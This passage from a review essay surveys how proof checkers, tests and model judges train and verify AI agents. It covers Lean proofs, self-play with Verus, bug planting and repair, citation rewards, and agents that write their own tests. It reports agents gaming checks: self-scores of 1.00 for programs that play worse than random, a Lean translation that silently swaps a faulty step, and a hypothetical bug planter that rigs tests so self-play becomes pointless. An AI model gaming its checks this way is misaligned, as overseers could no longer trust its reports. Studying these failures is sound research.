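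The split nearly eliminated the loss, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But the comparison with the ordinary game probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the ordinary game achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain here, compared with half in the original experiment. Kim and Lee note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference.

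The rewritten solutions weren't tested on people. The translations became shorter and better organised, which is encouraging, but 43% of the solver's answers were wrong and the translator had to keep those too. A tidy argument for a wrong answer could be harder to reject than the messy original. A "faithful" translation only has to give the same answer, so it may follow different reasoning from the solver's. That's fine for checking the answer, but not for finding out how the solver reached it.

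### Proofs that only a machine has read

Unlike a small verifier, which has trouble following confusing solutions, Lean's kernel accepts any valid proof, however long or badly organised. Training a model to produce proofs that the kernel accepts therefore doesn't specifically reward writing that people can read easily.

A proof can pass a machine check and still be too hard for people to follow. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that volunteers certified the proof within a day using several proof checkers, but mathematicians still couldn't follow it a week later. Alpöge later admitted that the 250,000 pages he had given as the length of his written version were a joke, and that it ran to about 60,000. The kernel accepted the proof even though Alpöge wrote that he had deliberately made it long and added, "I bet most is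 unnecessary in the end".

People have started to make sense of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. The guide describes the argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how far certain sums over the primes can exceed their expected size. The first step shows that a zero of the zeta function too far to the right would break that limit. The second uses a symmetry of the function to show that the remaining zeros lie on the line predicted by the hypothesis. A mathematician can grasp this outline in an afternoon, but nearly all the new mathematics is in the estimate.

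On the day Alpöge released the proof, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. All three were made with a great deal of help from AI, and each has a Lean proof:

- The most digested shows that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. It has a proof that people can read.
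- Next is the same kind of result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. People can technically read the paper and see its strategy, which is to compute an approximate solution and then prove that an exact one lies nearby. But it still needs a proper write-up.
- The least digested is the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which existed only in Lean.

All three results had formal proofs, so something else caused the difference in readability. Alpöge also worked on all three, so the authors' attitude to readers probably doesn't explain much of it. The Riemann argument may be harder, and somebody had already worked on writing up the other two. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest the Riemann proof, but notes that they can at least ask its human author for help.

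A readable proof without a machine check has the opposite problem. Also on 20 November, Torres recounts, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months, but within about eight hours of its release, several readers using AI models had reported problems.

Better tools could make formal proofs easier for people to read. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a model trained to shorten Lean proofs. It cut their length by an average of 87% on one set of problems and 57% on another. Its developers hope this will eventually make proofs readable as well as concise. AI-written proofs aren't always long to begin with. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) mentions that the first language-model prover for Lean found shorter proofs than Mathlib's own more than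 a third of the time. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, since the easiest way to shorten an argument is often to leave out steps a reader needs.

### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

A developer can also publish two versions of a proof, one for the kernel and one for people. OpenAI published both a Lean proof and a paper for an earlier Navier–Stokes result, which its AI agents had found and which allows an outside force on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof confirms only the theorem, not the rest of OpenAI's paper.

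They start with a simple example. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof that factors the expression as:

$$(x-1)(x+1)^2$$

This is wrong, as setting *x* to 0 shows: the original expression gives 1 and the factored one gives −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors:

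$$(x-1)^2(x+1)$$

Lean accepted it. Someone who read only the written argument and heard that Lean had accepted "the proof" would believe a false factorisation.

OpenAI's proof contains less obvious mismatches. One lemma concerns an operation *N* that differentiates a function in a fixed direction, and it limits how rough a function can become when *N* is undone. The paper and the closest Lean theorem give different bounds:

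$$\text{Paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Each subscript is the number of derivatives counted on that side. According to the paper, controlling *m* derivatives of the result takes *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the Lean theorem requires *m* + 5. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker, though still strong enough for the final result. Lean hasn't checked the paper's stronger bound.

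The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two solutions in a region. The Lean version also uses how steeply that difference changes, and it proves its bound by a different argument. Neither bound follows simply from the other.

These mismatches arise because the kernel checks only the Lean code, not the written proof. The AI model starts with a formal statement and a written proof, and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts a proof of the statement. If a written step is wrong, the model has to replace it to succeed, and if the step is right but awkward to formalise, the model may replace it anyway. A pass therefore doesn't show whether the written steps are valid.

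It does show them that the theorem is true. But a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative bound on another problem is relying on something no machine has checked. Bastounis and colleagues want referees to examine the paper as they would any other, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't avoid the problem, because someone would have to check that translation too. The researchers also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. No method can therefore work for every text, but checking a particular paper may still be possible. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the lemma, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. However, they already suspected a mismatch, and confirming it by hand was slow.

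As Torres notes, the Riemann proof doesn't have this problem yet, because there is no written version that could conflict with it. Once somebody publishes a readable account, the certificate won't automatically cover it.

### When the two go together

Outputs that pass a machine checker seem to be easier for people to read when roughly the same things are hard for the checker and the reader. A small verifier needs clear steps in a sensible order, and so does a person with 45 seconds to check the work. An output can pass and still be hard to read if the checker looks only at the final answer, can follow arguments that no person could, or checks a different version from the one people read.

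By the same reasoning, training a model to write code that passes unit tests should do little for the code's readability, because the tests check only what the code does. Training a model to cite sources may be more like training it against the small verifier. A model that judges whether a passage supports a claim has to read both, so it may favour passages that state the claim plainly. But this is a guess, because the experiments with human judges covered only maths solutions.

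Kim and Lee's method would allow a good human trial, because the solver's original and the translator's version give the same answer. Researchers could show each judge one version at random, so that any difference in judgement came from the writing. The problems should be harder than grade-school maths, and some judges should have much longer than 45 seconds. The wrong solutions should include both ordinary mistakes and ones from a sneaky translator, all in random order to avoid the pilot's flaw.

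The measure should again be *J*, the share of correct solutions that judges accept minus the share of wrong ones they accept. Suppose judges accept 70% of correct originals and 40% of wrong ones, a difference of 30 points. If they accept 90% of correct translations and 60% of wrong ones, the difference is still 30 points, so the translations are more convincing but no easier to judge. If they instead accept 85% and 25%, the difference doubles to 60 points, so the translations are easier to judge.

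Another group could question the model about individual steps instead of reading the whole solution. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a series of small checks by a fallible person is reliable. If a wrong solution has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, regardless of the earlier results, it has at most about a 3% chance of passing five. But if a correct solution passes each check 95% of the time, it passes all five only about 77% of the time, so more checks aren't always better. Their simulations used only models, and they cite an earlier experiment in which people's verdicts on single steps varied widely. A trial would have to measure how often people get each small check right.

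Formal proofs need a different test. Researchers could give mathematicians written proofs of true theorems, some with a faulty lemma. They could tell half the readers that Lean had accepted the theorem and see whether that half caught fewer of the faulty lemmas. They could then ask everyone to use the proof's main idea on a new problem, to see whether they had understood it.

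## How far proofs, tests and citations let agents improve without people

Agents can learn from outputs that do little for human readers, such as a proof that no mathematician can follow, as long as the checker's result is correct. How far they can improve this way depends on what else people have to provide. In ordinary training on verifiable rewards, people don't have to grade each attempt, but they still have to collect thousands of tasks, usually with correct answers or tests attached. Self-play removes much of that work too, because models set their own tasks, attempt them and learn from the checked results.

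The best-known example of improvement without people is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. The rules of those games determine who won. Language models need another way to have their output judged, and researchers have tried proof checkers, test runs and models that judge citations. Most published experiments use small open models, well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so their scores are mainly useful for comparing methods.

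### Proofs about invented specifications

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, was an early success with proofs. It learned by attempting problems in Lean and was rewarded when the kernel accepted its proof. Another model had translated those problems from ordinary mathematical language, so people had still written most of them.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, had a model invent the questions as well. They worked with Verus, a tool that checks programs in the language Rust against formal specifications. One model, the proposer, writes specifications. Another, the solver, writes programs together with the proof steps that Verus needs. Each round works like this:

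1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification in the pool.
2. Verus accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. The solver trains on the accepted programs, at most one per specification, starting from the original model each time.
4. Each specification gets a difficulty label from the share of attempts that passed: easy (80% or more), medium (20% to 80%), hard (under 20%) or impossible (none).
5. The proposer sees 12 labelled specifications, three of each difficulty, and writes new ones at a requested level, which join the pool.

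A typical specification describes a program that finds the largest number in a list. The precondition is that the list isn't empty, and the postcondition is that the result is in the list and no item is larger. The proposer could make this harder by requiring the second largest number instead. Before the solver sees a new specification, a modified version of Verus checks whether the specification is well formed, ignoring the program. On average, only 47.7% of distinct specifications passed. This check doesn't filter out weak specifications that a trivial program would satisfy.

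Verus gives much the same guarantee as Lean's kernel. Apart from possible bugs in Verus itself, it never accepts a program that breaks its specification. But it rejects some correct programs, because no general method can settle every question about every program. The researchers therefore trained the solver only on accepted programs. If they had compared attempts within a group, as *DeepSeekMath* does, a correct program that Verus failed to verify would have received a negative advantage, and the solver would have learned to avoid it.

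People supplied much less than usual. The pool started with 274 specifications, which an earlier system had translated from human-written problems in Dafny, another language for verified programs. The solver never trained on a human-written solution, although it started as a small Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters. The main experiment took about a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

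The table shows how often the solver succeeded on its first attempt on verified versions of MBPP and HumanEval, two standard sets of short programming tasks that it hadn't trained on.

| Method | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples, no training | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Training on the 274 starting specifications | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Self-play, training on every attempt | 11.3% | 7.8% |
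| Self-play, training only on what Verus accepted | 25.3% | 16.2% |

Given thousands of invented problems but no verdicts from the checker, the solver did about as well on MBPP as it had with the starting specifications alone, and worse on HumanEval. With the verdicts, its success rate more than doubled on MBPP and rose by about half on HumanEval. This is some of the clearest evidence that a checker can let a model improve without people grading its work.

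Wilf and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 9.6 times, but this figure is less reliable. It comes from a different experiment, in which self-play began with MBPP's own 78 specifications, so the model practised on the test questions, though without seeing any answers. The model reached 36.8% with self-play, against 3.8% when trained on those specifications alone. But prompting without any training achieved 6.5%, so comparing self-play with the 3.8% result overstates its benefit.

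The loop seems to help beyond producing more data. When the proposer wrote 1,000 specifications in one go, the solver reached 21.0% on the starting set. When it wrote 200 in each of five rounds, with training in between, the solver reached 42.3%. The difficulty labels, which let the proposer keep pace with a stronger solver, seem to explain little of this gain, since removing them lowered scores by only 5.6% on average. The proposer also wasn't very good at matching the intended difficulty. The solver's average pass rate was 36% on specifications meant to be hard and 55% on those meant to be easy. Variety mattered more than the labels, as showing the proposer the same examples every time lowered scores by 10.6%.

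### Planting bugs and repairing them

Most software has no formal specification, so an agent that works on ordinary code has to learn from tests. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of self-play for this. (Yuxiang Wei, who led the work at Meta, is not the Jason Wei of verifier's law.) A single model plants a bug in a real software project and then, under a different prompt, repairs it.

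Suppose a project contains a sort function and a test that expects 3, 1, 3 to become 1, 3, 3. In the planting role, the model explores the project, finds out how to run its tests, and changes the function so that it drops repeated numbers. The test now fails, so the model deletes it to hide the bug. In the repairing role, the model starts from the broken project and receives the deleted test as a description of what the code should do. When it has finished editing the code, the training system restores all the chosen test files to their original state, in case the model changed them, and runs them. The repair scores +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

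Automatic checks decide whether a planted bug is valid. The chosen tests have to pass on the original project, enough of them have to fail once the bug is added, and weakening the tests has to hide at least some of those failures. The system also restores each changed file separately. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, that file wasn't contributing to the bug, and the system rejects the bug.

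An invalid bug earns the planting role −1. A valid bug that every repair attempt fixes, or that none does, earns −0.8. Otherwise the reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed:

$$r = 1 - 1.8\,s$$

If one of eight attempts fixes a bug, the bug earns 0.775. If four fix it, it earns 0.1, and if six do, it earns −0.35. The formula favours bugs that are difficult but possible to fix, so that some attempts succeed and others fail. But when the researchers rewarded every valid bug equally, the results were almost as good. They suspect that one noisy number gives the model too little information about what makes a bug hard.

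Some of the harder bugs come from the model's own failed repairs. The project, with the failed repair left in, becomes a new task, and the model has to fix both the original bug and whatever the repair broke. Bugs in real software often build up in a similar way.

Self-play started from an early version of Code World Model, Meta's open coding model with 32 billion parameters. It raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects, and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 harder ones. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the same model on the same projects using issue descriptions that people had written or selected, with the matching tests and the commands to run them. The self-play version scored higher on both benchmarks throughout training. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which self-play never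 did, so the skill carried over to a different kind of request. The typical error in such comparisons is about 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, according to the paper. That is small compared with the 10.4-point gain, but it makes any narrow lead over training on human data less certain.

The system uses tests that people wrote, though it doesn't need anyone to write an issue report, select tests or explain how to run them. Every test file must already exist in the project, so the project's programmers have in effect supplied most of the checker. Their earlier changes to the code were also the source of many of the best bugs. When the researchers simply asked the model to introduce a bug, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and it learned least from those. It learned more from bugs made by deleting whole pieces of code, and most when it could also undo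 old changes recorded in the project's history.

Both roles, planting bugs and repairing them, seem to be necessary. Training only on planting bugs made the model worse at resolving issues, and training only on repairs, with bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, helped less than the full loop.

### Tests that an agent writes for itself

Many real tasks come without tests, so an agent has to write its own. *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to do this for programming-contest problems. The model writes a program, writes tests for it, runs them, reads the results and revises both. Training allowed up to three rounds of this, but the model can do more rounds in use.

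A model that writes both a program and its only tests could easily make the same mistake in both. During training, the system prevents this by checking the tests against a known correct solution. Suppose the model writes ten tests for a sorting program, and one of them wrongly lists 1, 3 as the correct output for 3, 1, 3. The correct solution returns 1, 3, 3 and fails that test, so the system never runs the test on the model's program. The model also gets a reward equal to the share of its tests that the correct solution passes, here 0.9. That reward applies only to the test-writing step, so the model isn't rewarded for writing a trivial program that is easy to test. It gets separate rewards for improving the program from one round to the next and for the quality of the final version.

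People supplied 11,151 problems for training, each with a correct solution and tests. Once trained, the model works without them. About 88% of the tests it wrote were correct by the end of training, up from about 50% early on.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, the model solved 38.7% after 25 rounds. The same starting model solved 32.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, with a single attempt and no tests of its own. About a third of that 5.9-point gain came in the first round, when the model solved 34.8% before revising anything. Two more rounds brought it to 36.7%, and the next 22 added only another 2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from the model checking its own work.

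Rewarding good tests also made revision less likely to break correct programs. With eight rounds, a version that learned only from the final result solved 36.1% of problems and broke 1.3% of the programs that had been correct at first. The version with rewards for tests solved 37.7% and broke none.

An agent can also use its tests to choose between finished attempts. *Kimi-Dev*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi-Dev*, describes a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that writes 40 candidate repairs and 40 tests for each software issue. The system discards tests that don't fail on the original code, since they can't have reproduced the bug. It then gives each repair a score:

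$$S = \frac{\text{failing checks it fixes}}{\text{all failing checks}} + \frac{\text{passing checks it preserves}}{\text{all passing checks}}$$

Suppose the remaining tests contain 10 checks that fail on the original code and 30 that pass. A repair that fixes 8 of the 10 and preserves all 30 scores 1.8. A repair that fixes all 10 but breaks 9 of the 30 scores 1.7, so the system ranks the first repair higher.

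The model resolved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one repair and one test per issue, and 60.4% with 40 of each. Running the tests was also much more informative than voting, since three repairs and three tests did better than choosing the most common answer among 40 repairs.

But the model had often written a working repair and failed to pick it. At least one of 30 attempts passed the benchmark's hidden tests for 73.8% of issues. Selecting with self-written tests therefore achieved a little under half of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. The true share is somewhat lower, because the self-written tests had 40 attempts to choose from and the 73.8% figure is based on 30. Yang and colleagues conclude that the test writer has room to improve.

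Training also depended on the true tests. A repair was rewarded only if it passed them, and a test was rewarded only if it failed on the faulty code and passed after the programmers' actual fix was applied. The agents in ReVeal and Kimi-Dev check their own work without help, but they learned to do so from solutions that people had provided.

### A model that judges citations

A language model can now judge answers during training, as human raters did for WebGPT and GopherCite. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Each citation points to a particular passage, so the judging model can compare the claim with that passage.

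For each claim, the judge rates support as 1 if the passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. Call this *r*. The judge also decides whether the passages are relevant, which gives *p*, either 1 or 0. If a claim has no citation, *p* is 1, and *r* is 0 if the claim needed one and 1 if it didn't. The two numbers combine into a score for the claim:

$$F = \frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

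The score is 0 if *r* and *p* are both 0. The citation reward for the whole answer is then:

$$R = 0.6\,\bar{F} + 0.4\,R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

Here *F̄* is the average score over all claims, and *R*<sub>format</sub> is the share of cited passages that really exist among the agent's search results. If the answer cites nothing, *R*<sub>format</sub> is 0. For an answer with a single claim that needs a citation, the rewards are:

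| Citation | *F* | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supports the claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partly supports it | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Relevant, but doesn't support it | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Oddly, a citation that doesn't support the claim scores 0.40, while leaving the claim uncited scores nothing. This advantage disappears in a longer answer. If nine claims out of ten have perfect citations, the answer scores 0.94 whether the tenth has a useless citation or none. Dropping the tenth claim raises the score to 1.00. That is a sensible incentive, but the reward still penalizes a useless citation and a missing one equally. The useless citation is worse for readers, because Ding and colleagues found that people trust an answer more when it has citations, even random ones.

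Citations make up only part of the reward. The main part comes from criteria that a language model writes for each question after searching for relevant material. During training, the model compares the agent's latest answers and adds criteria that separate good ones from bad ones. Some of these penalise habits such as copying search results word for word to score well on citations.

People supplied most of the roughly 9,000 training questions, about 5,000 of which came from collections of real users' queries. Before reinforcement learning, the agent was also trained on about 16,000 worked examples from GPT-5. The judge didn't have to be especially strong for the agent to improve. After 1,000 steps of training, the agent's average score on four benchmarks rose by 5.7 points when OpenAI models wrote the criteria and did the judging, and by 4.4 points when Qwen3-8B, the model the agent had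 started from, was used instead.

On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised citation precision (whether the cited passages are good) by 25.2 points and citation recall (whether claims have the support they need) by 20.0 points. Shao and colleagues split one training run into two branches, one with the citation reward and one without it, and the two performed comparably. They conclude that the written criteria drove the improvement. A language model's judgements clearly helped this agent improve, but there is little evidence that checking citation support contributed.

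The benchmark also uses a language model to score citations. An agent that learned to get high scores from one model might get them from another without becoming more reliable for human readers. The experiments with proofs and tests have less of this problem, because Verus or a benchmark's hidden tests determined whether the work had succeeded.

In *DeepRubric*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a model write the questions too. The model picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, breaks it into narrower questions and finds documents that answer each one. It then uses these to write a research question and a list of criteria for a good report. A second model checks that the documents support the criteria and that the question asks for what the criteria reward. This produced 9,064 training examples without expert labelling. Zhu and colleagues report that the resulting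 agent performed about as well as DR Tulu, with roughly a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning.

Citation quality has a weight of 0.2 in that system's total reward, alongside 0.5 for the criteria, 0.2 for format and 0.1 for searching. A report whose citations all scored zero could still earn up to 0.8 out of 1. In both systems, the agent also depends on documents that mostly come from people.

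### Why the loops still need human material

Models can improve by writing more of their own tasks, but the material they start from may limit what they learn. Wilf and colleagues increased the number of new specifications per round from 4,000 to 32,000. Success on MBPP rose from 21.8% to 32.0%, but success on HumanEval stayed at about 14%, presumably because the new problems all grew out of the same 274 starting specifications, which don't resemble HumanEval closely enough. When self-play started from HumanEval's own specifications, a similar increase raised success from 13.9% to 26.3%.

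There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that this kind of self-play can continue indefinitely. Wei and colleagues show that a clever enough bug planter, unlike a chess player, could win by making the game pointless. Its expected reward is highest when about 20% of repairs succeed, so it could write a test that passes at random one time in five. It would then earn that reward forever while the repairer learned nothing.

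The obvious defences don't fully work. If the rules forbid randomness, the test can calculate a pseudo-random result from the text of the repaired code. If the planter can't alter the tests, it can put the random failure in the program and scramble the code so that nobody can find it. Even an honest-looking planter could get stuck on one kind of task. For example, if the solver finds long multiplication hard, the planter can keep adding digits, and the solver would get slightly better at multiplication and at nothing else.

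These are possible strategies, not things the model did in the experiment, and a planter that doesn't understand its own situation may never discover them. But Wei and colleagues recommend limits in case one does. They want the planter to stay close to its original instructions and to work from a large and varied collection of real code. A person with only a Python interpreter, they point out, could master every detail of Python without learning most of what real software projects contain. They also advise against using self-play alone to improve a model's language, because models that communicate only with one another have no reason to stick to language that people understand.

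Their argument applies less directly to Propose, Solve, Verify, where the proposer can't tamper with Verus and doesn't train on a reward of its own. The proposer could still fill the pool with variations on one narrow problem. Verus can confirm that a program meets its specification, and a test run can confirm that a repair works, but neither can show that the task was worth practising.

### A discovery that came before its formal proof

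In all these experiments, the checker affects what the agent does next. It may not have done so for AI's most famous result in mathematics before the Riemann proof. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its agents found their Navier–Stokes proof, which allows an outside force, in about 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

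OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The staff launched groups of agents on all the problems that were still open. Some of the Navier–Stokes groups had to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others that it can break down. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their group.

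The staff also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations with no outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. This persuaded the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the others and showed them the Euler solution. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They switched to a more fully trained version of the model when it became available. The group that found the proof on 5 September had about 10,000 agents working at once. Navier–Stokes alone took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

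GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, then produced the Lean version. The agents had already reached their solution, so Lean's acceptance of the proof can't have helped them find it. The check mainly helped people. Quanta Magazine reported that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result, which they would otherwise have had to get from a long paper that nobody outside the company had seen before.

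This weakens the idea that agents need formal proofs to make discoveries, but doesn't refute it. OpenAI doesn't say what part formal checking played in training the model, or whether the agents checked any intermediate steps in Lean. The agents also relied on staff, who chose the problems, decided when to move agents between them and arranged for the groups to share ideas. Some human help may also have come from outside the company. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw nothing of the related work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, before that work was released. But it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely.

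A comparison would be more informative than a single run. Researchers could give several groups of agents the same open problem and let half the groups check each intermediate result in Lean. If those groups found proofs sooner, or wasted less time on false lemmas, formal checking would be helping agents find proofs as well as verify them. Since a complete formal proof of this size took only 17 hours, checking one lemma at a time should be fast enough to try.

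## Whether checks stay reliable when agents write them or train against them

In the self-play experiments that worked best, the agent couldn't change the checker. Wilf and colleagues' solver had no control over Verus, and Meta's system restored the test files before judging a repair. But coding agents in everyday use often edit a program and its tests in the same session. Even a checker that no agent can edit might become less informative once a model has trained for a long time to pass it.

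### Agents that rewrite a program and its tests

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that write both a program and its tests. They had language models write programs that play Atari video games, starting from a weak program and an initial set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the code and the latest test results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The model's own tests gave each program a score from 0 to 1. A separate evaluation, hidden from the model, measured how many points the final program scored over 30 complete games.

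In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. With nothing in place to block bad changes, GPT-5.5 gave its final program a perfect 1.00, but the program scored 7.4 points in the game. Random moves score 1.7 points, and the human reference score is 30.5.

Results were similar across seven models and five games. All 35 final programs had self-scores of at least 0.70, but 15 of them played worse than random. Six of the seven models finished Pong at −21, the lowest possible score, with self-scores between 0.83 and 1.00.

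Some agents never found a useful strategy, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, dropped to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. Nearly all of its own tests passed throughout, so it had no sign that anything had gone wrong. Tests can miss a failure like this even when the agent isn't trying to cheat, because an agent that misunderstands how the ball bounces can put the same mistake into both its program and its tests.

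The hidden evaluation was somewhat harsh because it changed how the games behaved, for example by sometimes repeating the player's previous action. The agents couldn't see these changes, so they had little reason to test for them. That may explain some of the low scores, but it doesn't explain why one program's score later fell from 17.6 points to 7.5 under the same evaluation.

### An outside acceptance check

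Guo and colleagues first tried stricter rules for the agents' own tests. One rule allowed only edits that made the tests stricter, and another required each new program to beat a trivial one. For four of the six models compared, both rules led to worse Breakout programs than having no rule. An agent can obey the first rule by adding demanding tests of rare situations, and a program that has become much worse can still easily beat a trivial one.

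They then added an outside acceptance check, meaning a test that decides whether to keep a change and that the agent can neither write nor see. Each round now had four steps:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and runs its tests as before.
2. A separate, fixed program plays hidden games with the current version and the new one, and works out an average score for each.
3. If the new version is clearly worse, the system restores the old program and the old tests. Otherwise it keeps the new ones.
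4. The agent learns whether the system accepted the change, and nothing else.

If the current version scores *b* and the new one scores *c*, the system accepts the change when:

$$c \ge b - \max(\delta_{\min},\ \rho\,|b|)$$

The last term is an allowance for luck, the larger of a fixed number of points and a fixed share of the current score. If those were one point and 10%, and the current program scored 14, a new version would need at least 12.6. The rule blocks only clear losses, so a new version can pass without being better.

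The table shows the Breakout results. Each figure is the average of three runs, followed by half the difference between the best run and the worst. In the third column, the system accepted or rejected each change based on the agent's own tests, and restored the old version after a rejection.

| Model | No protection | Own tests decide | Outside check | Outside check, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
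| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

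With the outside check, GPT-5.5's program scored about twice as high as without it, reaching half the human reference score. The model's self-score was 1.00 both times, so it didn't reflect the improvement.

All six models did better with the outside check than without protection, but each model had only three runs. With the check, GPT-5.5's best and worst runs were about 15 points apart, and Doubao's were 52 points apart. MiniMax did only 0.7 points better with the outside check than when relying on its own tests.

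The advantage also shrinks when every method gets the same number of attempts. The main experiment didn't ensure this, so the researchers ran a smaller one that did, with four models. The average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the agents' own tests decided and 15.4 with the outside check. About four fifths of the gain therefore came without any outside evidence, and DeepSeek did slightly better with its own tests than with the outside check (16.4 against 16.2). GPT-5.5 scored 19.9 when its own tests decided, compared with 7.2 in the main experiment. The researchers don't give the spread between runs here, so the outside check's 1.5-point lead could be due to chance.

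Keeping a good program once the agent had found one helped most. All three methods reached similar peaks, but unprotected agents lost an average of 6.9 points by the end, compared with 0.5 for those protected by their own tests and 0.4 for those protected by the outside check. This result is more modest than the paper's main claim, that reliable self-improvement needs a signal outside the agent's control. Being able to undo a change seems to matter a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show how much independent evidence adds.

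In three other games, the outside check improved 9 of 12 results, left two unchanged and made one slightly worse. GPT-5.5 went from 272 to 640 points in Space Invaders, but only from 779 to 801 in Ms. Pac-Man, where its runs differed by hundreds of points. DeepSeek and MiniMax stayed at −21 in Pong, the lowest possible score, where a check that blocks drops in score can't help.

The outside check can be wrong too. In a longer DeepSeek run, the check accepted a change that raised the score on its hidden games from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the score in the final evaluation from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later changes, so the program's final evaluation score stayed at 13.8.

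The outside check in these rounds was an ordinary program, and no person or second language model judged anything. The loop needed the check to be independent of the agent but did not need a human reviewer. This is good news for anyone who wants agents to improve unattended, and it makes human oversight look less necessary than the phrase "outside check" might suggest. People still chose the hidden games and the allowance for luck beforehand. Their job was unusually easy because an Atari game comes with its own score, which an agent that writes research summaries or redesigns a payroll system does not have.

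### A limit on what the agent's own evidence can show

An obvious response is to ask the agent to judge its tests more carefully. Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this may not be enough. Call *α* the share of good changes that a rule wrongly rejects, and *β* the share of bad changes that it wrongly accepts. If the rule uses only evidence that the agent can see, then:

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - d$$

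Here *d* measures how far the evidence from good changes differs from the evidence from bad changes. It is the largest difference between any one event's probability when the change is good and its probability when the change is bad. It ranges from 0, when good and bad changes look identical, to 1, when the evidence always tells them apart.

The proof takes a few lines. A rule accepts good changes with probability 1 − *α* and bad ones with probability *β*. "The rule accepts the change" is itself an event, so these two probabilities can differ by at most *d*:

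$$(1-\alpha) - \beta \le d$$

Rearranging this gives the bound. The left-hand side is also *J*, the measure from *Rate or Fate?*, so no rule can have a *J* greater than *d*.

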